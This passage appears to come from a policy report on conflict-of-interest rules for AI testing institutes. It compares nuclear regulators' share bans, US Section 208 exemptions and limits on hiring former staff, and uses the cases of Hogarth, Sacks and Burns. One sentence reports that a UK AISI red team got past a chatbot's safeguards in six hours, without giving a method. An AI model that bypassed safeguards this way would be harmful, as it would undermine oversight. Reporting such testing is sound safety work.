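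Of the five nominees in 2012, only Toyoshi Fuketa had research money from industry to report, and he was still eligible. His employer, a government research agency, had received 900,000 yen from a fuel company for a joint study and 578,322 yen for disposing of the waste.

In February 2014 the Nuclear Regulation Authority adopted softer limits for the two committees of outside experts that advise it on reactor and fuel safety. These also bar people who worked for a nuclear operator in the previous three years, but researchers who had no direct part in running the nuclear business are exempt. The authority can make other exceptions, for example when too few people have the necessary expertise, but it must publish its reasons. Every year, members declare their industry jobs, research funding and any personal pay of at least 500,000 yen a fiscal year from one company, and the authority publishes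 this information.

### The dispute over Satoru Tanaka

The limits for commissioners lasted less than two years in practice. In May 2014 a new government nominated Satoru Tanaka, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Tokyo. Citing university records they obtained, Saito and Hamada report in *Independence of Japan's nuclear regulator questioned after shakeup* that he had received 6 million yen for research from three nuclear-related companies between fiscal 2004 and 2010. Tanaka had also declared at least 500,000 yen from a foundation linked to Tepco for the year to March 2012. The foundation said it had paid him to judge research grants.

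Parliament approved the nomination in June. In July the newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported two further ties (Otani, *New nuclear watchdog commissioner received additional industry payment*). Tanaka had sat on an advisory committee at Mitsubishi FBR Systems, a maker of nuclear plants, until June, and had chaired a panel at the fuel company Japan Nuclear Fuel until March. He had been paid for both roles but hadn't declared the payments when he joined one of the authority's special committees in April. The university had blacked out the amounts, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were above the limit.

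Even without those payments, Tanaka's eligibility under the 2012 limits would be doubtful. His research donations only had to be disclosed, and the Tepco-linked foundation may not have counted as a nuclear operator. But he had been a director of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, until fiscal 2012, well under three years before he took office in September 2014. If the limits covered the forum, he was ineligible.

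The government never had to settle the question, because it did not use the guidelines, which dated from 2012, when the Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ) was in power. "We do not refer to the guidelines set by the DPJ," the environment minister, Nobuteru Ishihara, told parliament, adding that there were no plans to write new ones. How firm a fixed ban is depends on its legal status. The NRC would have to amend a federal regulation to change its ban, whereas Japan's limits on past ties were a guideline that the next government could ignore.

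Tanaka's defenders argued that industry money was normal in the field. Industry analysts told Saito and Hamada that any nuclear energy expert in Japan would have received some, and Akihiro Sawa of a business-backed think tank said that universities now pushed professors to compete for outside funds. But the government had evidently managed to fill the original five seats under the stricter rules. None of those commissioners had received research money from a utility or plant operator in the three years before their appointment. Fuketa had earned about 460,000 yen, just under the limit, from one operator over three years for lectures and teaching texts.

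World Nuclear News' *First reshuffle at Japanese regulator* argued that the three-year ban had "obviously reduced the pool" of qualified candidates when the authority needed to grow quickly. The article described the ban as covering everyone who worked at the authority, but the Cabinet Secretariat's text covers only the chairman and commissioners. The ban must have excluded some good candidates for those five posts, but it can't explain a shortage of inspectors.

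Some opponents of Tanaka's appointment cared more about the simultaneous departure of the seismologist Shimazaki, the commissioner most critical of the industry, whose safety demands had effectively blocked one reactor's restart. The anti-nuclear campaigner Tetsunari Iida called Shimazaki's removal the main purpose of the reshuffle, though the government said Shimazaki had wanted to go. Rules on shares and past jobs can't stop a government from replacing a regulator it finds inconvenient.

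### Changes at the NRC in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) directing the NRC to reorganise, cut staff and speed up licensing. The order also required the NRC to reduce the reactor safeguards committee's personnel and functions to the minimum the law allows. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the nuclear industry, objected in Government Executive (2025) that the committee had recently added members to deal with new reactor designs and would now have to lose some.

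By July the NRC had only three commissioners and no chairman, because David Wright's term had ended while the Senate was still considering his renomination, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC confronts "unprecedented position"* (2025). The vacancy mattered for the share ban because the chairman decides on waivers and extra time to sell. The 2022 directive doesn't say who makes those decisions when there is no chairman, though other rules may.

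The committee's March 2026 bylaws put the cuts into effect. The committee now focuses on proposed reactors and proposed safety standards, and advises on the hazards of existing reactors only when the Commission asks. This makes the committee less independent, because the Commission can avoid unwelcome advice about an existing plant by not asking for it. Members who think the committee has ignored a safety problem may still write to the Commission, but only in their own names and without using the committee's resources for the technical work.

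The bylaws still have detailed recusal rules, and the share ban still covered committee members in August 2026. But recusals weaken a small committee more than a large one. Two recusals would leave 13 people on a committee of 15, but only four on a committee of six. A smaller committee will therefore face more pressure to grant waivers, or to choose members who know too little about the industry to have conflicts.

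### Should AI institutes copy these bans?

A share ban is clear, so applicants can check it before they apply, and managers can't make an exception for a favourite colleague by calling a holding small. It is also fairly hard to evade, because it covers spouses, trusts and options. But it still depends on people filling in a form honestly and on someone keeping track of the forms. In 2021 the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Prohibited Security Ownership Process* recommended clearer responsibility for tracking the forms and better quality checks.

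The main objection to bans is that they shrink the pool of experts, but the effect depends heavily on which tie is banned. The table shows how three of the nuclear rules would affect Adviser A if an AI body copied them.

| Rule | Effect on Adviser A |
|---|---|
| NRC's share ban | A sells the Anthropic shares within 90 days and can serve |
| Japan's 2012 limits for commissioners | A can't serve for another 28 months |
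| Japan's 2014 limits for advisory committees | The same, unless A did only research at Anthropic or the body publishes a reason for an exception |

An AI institute would lose far fewer experts by banning shares than by banning people who recently worked for AI companies. Some people would turn down a post rather than give up shares that might double in value, but the institute could still hire anyone willing to sell, as Ian Hogarth did. A three-year ban on former employees would exclude many of the people with recent experience of training frontier models, even if they sold their shares. Since models change so quickly, much of their knowledge would be out of date by the time they became eligible.

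An AI institute could reasonably ban shares in frontier developers for everyone who tests models or supervises the tests, and judge former jobs case by case. The list of banned companies would be short, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon would be difficult because they are large holdings in ordinary index funds. If the institute followed the NRC and restricted only specialised funds, testers could keep their pensions in a general fund but could not hold a fund that invests mainly in AI companies.

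Outsiders could more easily find out whether CAISI has such a ban than whether UK AISI does. US agencies can ban particular holdings through supplemental ethics regulations, as the NRC explained when it adopted its own ban in the Federal Register (1994), and these regulations are public. UK AISI's introductory page lists no forbidden holdings, but the institute could put a ban in its staff handbook or employment contracts, which outsiders would not see. The closest thing to a published ban is the independence requirement in the EU's AI Act, which doesn't specify which shares experts must sell.

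## Shares in AI companies: selling, stepping aside or getting a waiver

A US agency without a share ban like the NRC's relies on Section 208, which by itself would bar an official who owns even one share in a company from working on a matter affecting that company. Congress therefore let the Office of Government Ethics exempt interests too small or remote to affect an official's work. If CAISI hired Adviser A, these exemptions would determine how many of the 2,000 Anthropic shares A could keep without a waiver.

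### The limits for small holdings

The limit depends on how the company is connected to the matter. The table gives the amounts in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), with an example for someone who owns Anthropic shares.

| Type of matter | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A specific matter in which the company is a party | Testing an Anthropic model | $15,000 in all the parties together |
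| A specific matter that affects the company without its being a party | Testing a rival's model | $25,000 in all affected companies together |
| A general rule for an industry | Drafting a licensing rule for frontier models | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all of them |

The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the first limit from $5,000 to $15,000. The Office's August 2024 guide for ethics officials, *Conflicts of Interest Considerations*, still points them to the same exemptions.

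Shares that belong to a spouse or minor child count towards the limit. In one of the regulations' examples, an employee is evaluating bids for a computer contract, and the employee and their spouse each own $8,000 of stock in a bidder. Each holding is under the limit, but together they total $16,000, so the employee needs a waiver to continue.

Officials can hold any amount in diversified mutual funds. An official with $100,000 in diversified funds that own some Anthropic stock could still test Anthropic's models. For funds that concentrate on one industry, the limit is $50,000 across all the official's funds in that industry. A could therefore sell the Anthropic shares, put $50,000 of the proceeds into a fund of AI companies and stay within the rules, although A would still profit from an AI boom.

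The Office of Government Ethics advises that Section 208 requires shareholders to stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the company's finances, whether or not it would affect the share price. The rule can therefore apply to a tester who owns shares in a trillion-dollar company, even if one test result would hardly move the share price. The size of the gain or loss matters only when someone applies for a waiver. The Office also generally treats a matter that affects a subsidiary as affecting its parent, so an official with $16,000 in Alphabet shares would probably have to stay out of tests of Google DeepMind's models.

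### What Anthropic's listing changed

The exemptions cover only publicly traded securities, which for company shares means those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and traded on an exchange such as Nasdaq. Anthropic's Class A shares began trading there on 19 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Before that date, even one Anthropic share would have disqualified A from testing an Anthropic model without a waiver. The same is still true of shares in any unlisted AI company.

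At the offering price of $83, 180 shares are worth $14,940 and 301 are worth $24,983. To test Anthropic's own models, A would therefore have to sell 1,820 of the 2,000 shares. Selling 1,699 would be enough for testing rivals' models or drafting general rules, as long as A and A's family owned no other affected stock.

These numbers change with the share price. The table uses the opening and closing prices on the first day of trading from Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) and the next day's close from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

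| Price | A's 2,000 shares | Most shares within $15,000 | Most shares within $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering price, $83.00 | $166,000 | 180 | 301 |
| Opening price on 19 November, $111.50 | $223,000 | 134 | 224 |
| Close on 19 November, $97.17 | $194,340 | 154 | 257 |
| Close on 20 November, $88.30 | $176,600 | 169 | 283 |

If A had kept exactly 180 shares based on the offering price, they would have been worth about $17,500 by the end of the first day. Once an official knows that a holding has passed the limit, they have to stop work on the matter, get a waiver or sell the excess. The regulations suggest leaving a standing order with a broker to sell when the value goes over $15,000. A could also keep fewer shares. A holding of 100 would stay within the limit until the price passed $150.

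The listing helps less with other kinds of lab equity. The regulations' definition of a security includes shares, bonds and limited partnership interests, but not options, so a former employee probably couldn't use the small-holding exemptions for unexercised options, however little they were worth. Anthropic also has a second class of stock, Class N, but its announcement of the listing concerned only Class A. If A's 2,000 shares were Class N, an ethics official would have to check whether they counted as publicly traded.

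At the time of the offering, Anthropic privately sold about $26 billion of Class N shares to seven technology companies. The buyers included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose chief executive sits on the President's Council. A test of an Anthropic model could now affect those companies as investors too. The effect on a company as large as Nvidia may be too indirect to disqualify its shareholders, but an ethics official can no longer assume that only Anthropic shares matter.

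### How much stock the staff have

A's holding is far below the average for someone from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counted about 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units in the company's prospectus, the document it had to publish for investors. Restricted stock units are promises of shares to people who stay long enough. Valued at $83 each, the options and units total $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. That average is more than 2,900 times the $15,000 limit and about 260 times what A owns.

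The average doesn't describe a typical employee, because early employees presumably have far more than recent ones, though the prospectus doesn't show how the awards are distributed. It also doesn't subtract the tax employees will owe or what they have to pay to exercise their options, which averages $2.91 per option and totals $5.2 billion. On the other hand, it leaves out any shares that employees already own outright.

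Estimates of the distribution are rougher. Cameron cites a model by Hill.com in which nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, up to 2,800 of them had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, estimated that at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more. Even if these estimates are much too high, the small-holding exemptions would barely help people hired from Anthropic. Someone with $10 million in shares could keep only 0.15% of them and still test Anthropic's models.

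Such a person would also have trouble getting a waiver under the size test, which compares the holding with their other assets. Most of an early employee's wealth may be in Anthropic shares. Selling or stepping aside would usually be the only realistic choices.

An employee who sells $10 million of shares still has $10 million before tax and loses only the chance of further gains. But people usually forfeit unvested stock when they leave a company. At the offering price, the restricted stock units were worth about $85 billion, or over a third of the total. Employees who joined a government institute would probably lose their unvested units even if the institute had no conflict rules, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned before any of his equity vested.

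### Shares that nobody can sell yet

The listing made it much easier to sell Anthropic shares, but not immediately. When companies go public, early investors and staff usually agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling for a set period so they don't flood the market. Anthropic's lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that people could get from options and other awards.

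The company is releasing the shares in stages. According to MarketWatch, current and former staff, consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. More will be released on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, bringing the number available to about 1.6 billion, or roughly a tenth of the total. Another 1.7 billion will follow after the company reports its 2026 results, and the rest will be released in batches over the next year.

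According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), a filing from before the listing capped the first release at 10% of the locked-up securities held by staff and the others in that group. If the company applied the cap evenly, A could have sold 200 shares on the first day and would have had 1,800 left. At the offering price, those would be worth $149,400, still about ten times the limit for testing Anthropic's models.

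A might therefore be willing to sell everything and still have a conflict of interest for much of 2027. A couldn't meet a 90-day deadline like the NRC's without an extension. Recusal would be legal but would leave A with very little to test, because a holding above $25,000 also rules out work on rivals' models whenever the results could affect Anthropic. A could probably still develop general testing methods, as long as the work didn't focus on particular companies.

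A short waiver might be reasonable here. The government could let A work on rivals' models until the lock-up ended, if A sold shares at every release date and did no work on Anthropic's models. The waiver would still have to pass the size test, so it would be easier to justify if A had substantial savings elsewhere and colleagues senior to A checked A's conclusions.

Advisers should also sell before they see any test results. Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, a tester who learned about a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model and then sold might be trading on inside information. An institute could avoid this by agreeing on a sale schedule with each recruit before giving them access to models.

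### Tax relief that part-time advisers can't use

Under *26 U.S.C. § 1043*, regular federal employees can get a certificate that lets them defer capital gains tax on a forced sale, but special government employees can't. Suppose A had paid $2.91 for each share, the average exercise price for outstanding options. Selling 1,820 shares at $83 would produce a gain of about $145,800. At a 20% tax rate, A would owe about $29,000 and, as a special government employee, couldn't postpone the bill. For someone selling $10 million of stock with the same purchase price per share, the bill would be about $1.9 million.

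The relief only defers the tax, which A would normally have to pay eventually. Without it, A loses the use of the money in the meantime. But a part-time adviser might serve for only a few weeks a year, and few people would bring forward a seven-figure tax bill for that. The exclusion therefore encourages part-time advisers to keep their shares and ask for a waiver, although selling would protect the advice better.

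The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) justifies the relief as a way to get qualified people into the executive branch and maintain public confidence. Both reasons apply to part-time experts too. One argument for excluding them is that they can step aside more easily, since the agency doesn't need them every day. That is convincing for an FDA committee member who misses one meeting in five, but less so for an AI adviser who has a conflict over nearly every frontier model.

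Regular employees can also miss out on the tax deferral. The Office of Government Ethics can't issue a certificate for shares that someone has already sold, so a recruit who sells everything before asking the ethics office gets no relief. The certificate also covers only capital gains. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a Commerce Department employee has to sell shares acquired through options, but the gain counts as ordinary income, so the employee can't defer the tax. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and many of the people it might want to hire have options.

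### Ian Hogarth's agreement

The UK AI Security Institute's best-documented case is its first chair, Ian Hogarth. When he took over its predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in June 2023, he had investments in four companies that fell directly within its scope. These were Anthropic, the AI safety company Conjecture, the AI security company Lakera, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. He agreed on conditions with the Permanent Secretary, the senior civil servant in the department responsible for the taskforce. The main ones appear in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025):

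- He would not hold investments directly related to the institute's work.
- He would stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He would not share non-public information from the role with his outside interests.

Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in another AI company, Faculty, even though the department considered it out of scope. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal financial gain from them.

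The agreement also fixed the price of the shares Hogarth sold at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from any rise between his appointment and the sale. This is stricter than the NRC's 90-day rule, which lets employees keep any gain made before they sell. The fixed price removed any reason for Hogarth to delay the sale or to favour the companies in the meantime.

The condition cost Hogarth the chance of a very large profit. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. After the offering, its 13.4 billion outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The value of an individual share rose by a much smaller multiple, because the company issued many new shares in between.

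Selling was a condition of his agreement with the department, which the newspaper report of the sale had not made clear. It is still not publicly known whether the institute's researchers, who run the tests, have to accept similar conditions.

The published account doesn't give the size of any stake, the dates of the sales or the names of the buyers. The buyers matter because someone who bought Anthropic shares at an old price may have got a bargain. If they were Hogarth's business associates, the benefit could have stayed within his circle, though nothing published suggests that it did. The account also doesn't explain how the Stability AI arrangement works, so outsiders can't tell whether he agreed to give any profits to charity.

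Hogarth also declared financial interests that the department decided were unrelated to the institute's work. The register names his wife's carbon-removal company, Supercritical, but not the other companies she has invested in. Those companies may well have nothing to do with AI safety, but outsiders can't check the department's decision without knowing which companies they are. Whether a company's business is related to the institute's work can also change quickly as AI spreads into new industries.

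He remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, throughout. Under the agreement, he stays out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell companies directly within the institute's scope. He also gives up any direct economic interest in them, unless he is only a passive minority investor in a shared fund. These conditions prevent him from using the institute's information to guide Plural's investments. They are less clear about the institute's decisions, because the published recusal covers procurement but doesn't mention which models to test or how to report the results.

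The February 2025 version of the register doesn't show when the department first published it, so readers can't tell whether outsiders could see the conditions while Hogarth was still selling. It gives 9 December 2025 as the end of his term, so it doesn't show what conditions have applied to the chair since then. For the period it covers, "norm observed" is a fair verdict on divestment, but public disclosure was only partial.

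### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, sold some investments and kept many others under White House waivers. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that his sales included holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

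That number may overstate Sacks's financial interest in federal AI policy. Many technology companies use AI, and a small software company with a chatbot has less to gain from that policy than a developer of frontier models. The investments also belong partly to the firm's other investors. But a policy that helped the whole industry could raise the value of a large part of the portfolio at once, even if no single company mattered much to him.

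According to the article, such waivers are meant to explain why the public interest justifies hiring someone from the industry and to disclose that person's related investments. This sounds like the need test, but the White House would have had to rely on the size test because Sacks was an individual adviser, not a committee member.

As Kirkpatrick's waiver showed, that test favours wealthy people. A $50 million stake would be only 5% of a $1 billion portfolio. It would probably tempt a billionaire less than a surgeon, but it is hard to believe that it wouldn't matter at all. Judging each stake separately would make the problem worse, because hundreds of investments could each look small while adding up to a large bet on AI.

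Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". Clark mainly objected that they lacked rigorous and objective analysis, and that their sweeping scope was highly unusual. Clark also compared the waivers to a presidential pardon in advance, because they allowed conduct that criminal law would normally forbid.

Every Section 208 waiver does that, including the surgeon's, so the comparison is a weak objection by itself. The complaint about scope is stronger. An official considering a waiver for one meeting can estimate how much the shares could gain or lose, but nobody can do that for an adviser's whole portfolio and every AI policy that might come up. Clark also claimed the aim was to let Sacks profit from his position. Outsiders would find that difficult to prove, but they can conclude that the analysis was too weak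 without proving it.

Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of positions and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts of interest among his firm's investments. The sales count in his favour, since he apparently gave up some of the investments most closely connected with frontier AI, but they don't show whether his remaining investments were acceptable.

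His second point is harder to reconcile with the law, because an official with no disqualifying interest doesn't need a waiver. The Office may have meant that his remaining interests were too small to influence him, which would be a judgement about how serious the conflict was. The Office's agreement is useful support, but it doesn't replace the White House's own reasons.

The dispute intensified in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order that Sacks had helped shape. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure, arguing that different rules in every state would slow the industry.

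It isn't clear that Sacks needed a waiver to work on the order, because the order may not have counted as a particular matter. In the regulations' examples, a rule for meat-packing companies counts, but a safety rule for all employers doesn't. A national policy on AI laws could be classified either way, since some state laws apply mainly to AI developers and others to anyone who uses the technology. If the order was too broad for Section 208 to apply, Sacks could have worked on it without a waiver and kept all his investments.

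Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, said he was more worried about Sacks's judgement than about the investments, and objected that Sacks paid no attention to the risks of AI. Selling the other 400 investments wouldn't have addressed this complaint, which was about bias. The White House could have addressed it by also listening to advisers who were more worried about safety.

### Two AI officials and a surgeon

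| | John Kirkpatrick | Ian Hogarth | David Sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Temporary member of an FDA committee | Chair of UK AISI | White House adviser |
| Sold | Nothing | Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty | Amazon, Meta, xAI and others |
| Kept | $25,000 to $50,000 in two competitors | Stability AI without personal gain, and investments judged unrelated | With his firm, more than 400 investments with ties to AI |
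| Scope of the arrangement | One meeting | His term as chair | A wide range of policy work |

Kirkpatrick's waiver was the easiest to defend. He had one of 12 votes on one drug, and the FDA published the size of his holding before the meeting. Sacks had much more influence over much broader questions, so under the Institute of Medicine committee's severity test, his investments should have been treated more strictly. They seem to have been treated more leniently, because the White House waived conflicts across a whole field of policy, while the FDA waived one conflict for one day.

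Hogarth's agreement had the strictest financial terms. Under US law, each of his four main investments would have disqualified him, whatever its size, because none of the companies was publicly traded in 2023. A US waiver might have let him keep them, but the department required him to sell them or give up the gains. The FDA was more open about amounts, however, as the size of Hogarth's stake in Anthropic has not been made public.

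An AI institute could combine the two approaches by requiring a sale and publishing the value of the holding in broad ranges. Hogarth's fixed price would also help with the lock-up problem, because A could agree to give away anything the remaining shares earned above their value on the day of appointment. A would still lose money if the price fell, so A would still have a reason to avoid bad news about Anthropic. Agreeing with a buyer to sell the shares later at a fixed price would prevent both gains and losses, but lock-ups commonly forbid that kind of deal. A should stay out of tests of Anthropic's models until the lock-up ends on the last shares.

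## Past and later jobs at AI companies

Selling all 2,000 Anthropic shares would end Adviser A's financial interest in the company, but the job A left eight months ago would still raise doubts about A's impartiality. Section 208 doesn't cover former employers, so US agencies handle past jobs under their impartiality rules.

### The first year after leaving

The FDA's appearance test comes from *Personal and business relationships*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that applies to all federal employees. Employees have a "covered relationship" with anyone they worked for in the past year, even as a consultant, director or trustee. They usually need an appearance authorization to work on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which that employer is a party.

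Government employees can be barred from decisions about a former employer even after cutting all ties with it. The US Department of Agriculture's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* gives the example of an employee who left a firm two months ago that is now bidding for a contract. The employee has cut all ties with the firm and moved their retirement savings, but is still not allowed to recommend the winner.

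Whether the agency should authorize someone depends on the task. In one example in the regulations, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission has just left a brokerage. Investigating that brokerage for insider trading may be too sensitive for the employee, but they might be allowed to review one of its routine filings. For A, judging whether an Anthropic model is safe to release is more like the investigation, while checking that the testing software ran properly is more like reviewing the filing.

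The rule has a large gap for AI testing, because it applies only when the former employer is a party. Anthropic wouldn't normally be a party to a test of an OpenAI model, even if a bad result would help Anthropic. A could also start work immediately on a licensing rule for all frontier developers. However, under the Code of Federal Regulations, supervisors may keep someone off a task because of impartiality concerns that these rules don't cover. CAISI could use that power to keep A off work involving Anthropic's closest rivals for a few months.

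The year also ends on a fixed date, even if a friendship continues. In another of the regulations' examples, a Defense Department official is testing a jet engine made by a division that the official's lifelong best friend runs. The two don't have a covered relationship, but the official could reasonably conclude that people would doubt the test. A could be in the same position with a former manager at Anthropic years from now, and the ethics office might never learn of the friendship unless A mentioned it.

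A year may also be too short when testers would be judging their own work. The NRC's reactor safeguards committee bars members from reviewing work they did elsewhere, however long ago. An AI institute could sensibly combine the two rules, barring testers from work involving a former employer for one year and from testing models they helped to build for good. It would still have to decide what counts as a tester's own work, because companies reuse data and training methods from one model to the next. For example, if A had designed part of Claude's safety training, A should probably stay out of tests of that part in later models too.

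### Large leaving payments

The recusal lasts two years if the former employer gave the person a special payment as they were entering government, though the agency can waive it. The Code of Federal Regulations calls this a "covered payment", which older editions called an "extraordinary payment". In the 2005 edition, the threshold was $10,000, and the payment could be cash or an investment interest.

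Ordinary severance pay doesn't trigger the longer recusal. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company vice-president becomes an ambassador, and the board pays the severance set out in the company's bylaws plus $50,000 that it hasn't given to other departing officers. Only the $50,000 triggers the longer recusal.

For people from AI companies, the most likely payment of this kind is stock. A company could make a government job much more attractive by letting one person keep the unvested shares that staff usually forfeit when they leave. That could be generous support for public service, but it would also give the new official a reason to feel grateful to the company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary payments from former employers* (2021), if Anthropic had done this for A, the two-year recusal would have started when A received the shares, and selling them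 later wouldn't have shortened it.

### Outside jobs and general rules

Section 208 does cover the finances of the nonprofit where A works now. But if A joined a federal advisory committee as a special government employee and kept that job, A could use the standing exemption for committee members who advise on general rules.

The Department of Health and Human Services explains that this exemption also covers a prospective employer. Section 208 therefore wouldn't stop someone who had agreed to join OpenAI next month from advising on a rule for the whole industry. The main limit is that the rule can't have a "special or distinct effect" on the member or the employer, except as part of a class.

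Suppose the committee was considering whether to require independent safety tests, and A's nonprofit sold such tests. If dozens of organisations could do the work, the nonprofit would be one member of a class. If only two could, the effect on it would probably be distinct, and A would need a waiver or would have to step aside. The exemption is also less useful for employees of frontier developers, because a rule that applies only to the largest models may affect very few companies.

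### How long A would have to wait

The table compares the rules on old jobs, assuming that A has already sold the shares.

| Rule | What A would have to stay out of | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| US one-year look-back | Specific matters with Anthropic as a party, unless the agency authorizes A | 4 months |
| US recusal after a special payment | The same matters, unless the agency grants a waiver | 16 months, if A received the payment on leaving |
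| Japan's 2012 limits for nuclear commissioners | The whole post | 28 months |
| IPCC conflict policy | Nothing, if the old job can't reasonably affect A's behaviour now | None |

The IPCC can safely ignore expired interests because one author's loyalty to an old employer is unlikely to change a chapter, whereas one tester could easily affect the verdict on a model. But Japan's approach would keep A from testing anyone's models, even though the doubts about A mostly concern Anthropic. The American rule suits AI testing better than either, provided that the institute also considers rivals and past work.

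### Who works at the institutes

Several leaders of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have industry backgrounds. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, and research director Pawan Mudigonda was on the Google DeepMind team behind AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms. The director, Henry de Zoete, has been a technology investor and founder as well as a government adviser. The institute's introductory page doesn't give dates for these jobs, so readers can't tell whether any of them would fall within a one-year look-back.

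The early American institute had a similar mix. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* introduced Paul Christiano as head of AI safety in 2024. He had run a language model alignment team at OpenAI but left in 2021, so the one-year rule no longer applied to that job.

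The main argument for hiring such people is that the institutes couldn't test models properly without them. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. Someone who has trained a frontier model can fill in some of those gaps and knows better where to look for problems. Without such staff, the institute would depend even more on what the companies chose to tell it, which would defeat much of the purpose of independent testing.

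This is a good argument for having some former company staff, but it doesn't show that every tester needs that background. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Adam Beaumont, who was interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. When a test involves a staff member's former employer, an institute with about 100 technical staff should usually be able to find someone else to lead it, and the former employee could still answer technical questions.

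Former employees won't necessarily be too kind to their old company. Some leave because they think it is careless, as Jacob Coxon did, and might judge it too harshly. Companies also have their own reason to want a recusal rule. OpenAI, for example, might be reluctant to give an unreleased model to someone who recently worked for Anthropic and could go back.

CAISI's staff are subject to the federal one-year rule, which is public. It is not publicly known whether UK AISI has an equivalent for staff testing a former employer's models. General civil service rules on conflicts presumably apply, but outsiders can't tell from them whether someone who joins from Google DeepMind can test Gemini in their first month.

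The British government can publish this kind of information. In August 2026 Sovereign AI, another of its AI units, published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) for its new managing partner. UK AISI wouldn't need to publish as much about junior researchers. A paragraph explaining how it assigns former company staff to tests would answer the main question without naming anybody.

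### Why Collin Burns lost the CAISI job

In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI within days of being chosen, apparently because of past work at Anthropic. Reports differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell wrote that Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. An earlier version of that story said Burns would leave CAISI, which suggests that the reporter's sources were unclear too.

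Other outlets reported that Burns had already started as director. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that he had been in the job for four days.

The rules that applied depended on whether Burns had become a federal employee. If he had, an ethics official could have told him which matters to avoid or authorized him to take part in them. If he was still a candidate, the department could choose someone else without giving a reason.

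Burns's most recent job raised a conflict-of-interest question because it was at Anthropic, one of the main companies whose models CAISI tests. Former Anthropic staff often have a lot of equity, though it isn't publicly known whether he did. The government was also in a serious dispute with the company, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A reasonable person might have wondered whether someone who had just left Anthropic could be neutral.

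Even so, the dispute explains Burns's removal better than the conflict rules do. The reports attribute his removal to Anthropic and don't mention any objection to his earlier work at OpenAI, whose models CAISI also tests. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. None of the reports mentions an attempt at recusal or divestment, which an ethics office would normally try first.

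The department doesn't seem to have excluded people with industry ties in general, either. Public Citizen's *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* found apparent conflicts of interest among more than a quarter of the department's senior Trump appointees. That count comes from an advocacy group and covers the whole department, so it is weak evidence about CAISI, but it makes a sudden concern for strict impartiality less plausible.

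A recusal for Burns would have been fairly simple to write. He would have sold any Anthropic shares and, for a year after leaving the company, stayed out of tests of its models and negotiations with it. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, could have made decisions on those matters instead. Burns could still have run the centre's work on general testing methods and on most other companies' models.

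Excluding Anthropic from the director's duties would have had drawbacks. It is one of the leading developers, so the gap would have been noticeable, and Burns would have had trouble approving a report that compared its models with OpenAI's. If the department thought that was too much, it could have said so and given him a different role. Instead, CAISI had a director who left after three months, followed by an acting director.

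Conflict-of-interest rules offer little protection against political pressure of this kind. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even an adviser with no ties to any AI company could find it hard to give unwelcome advice under that arrangement.

### Jobs taken afterwards

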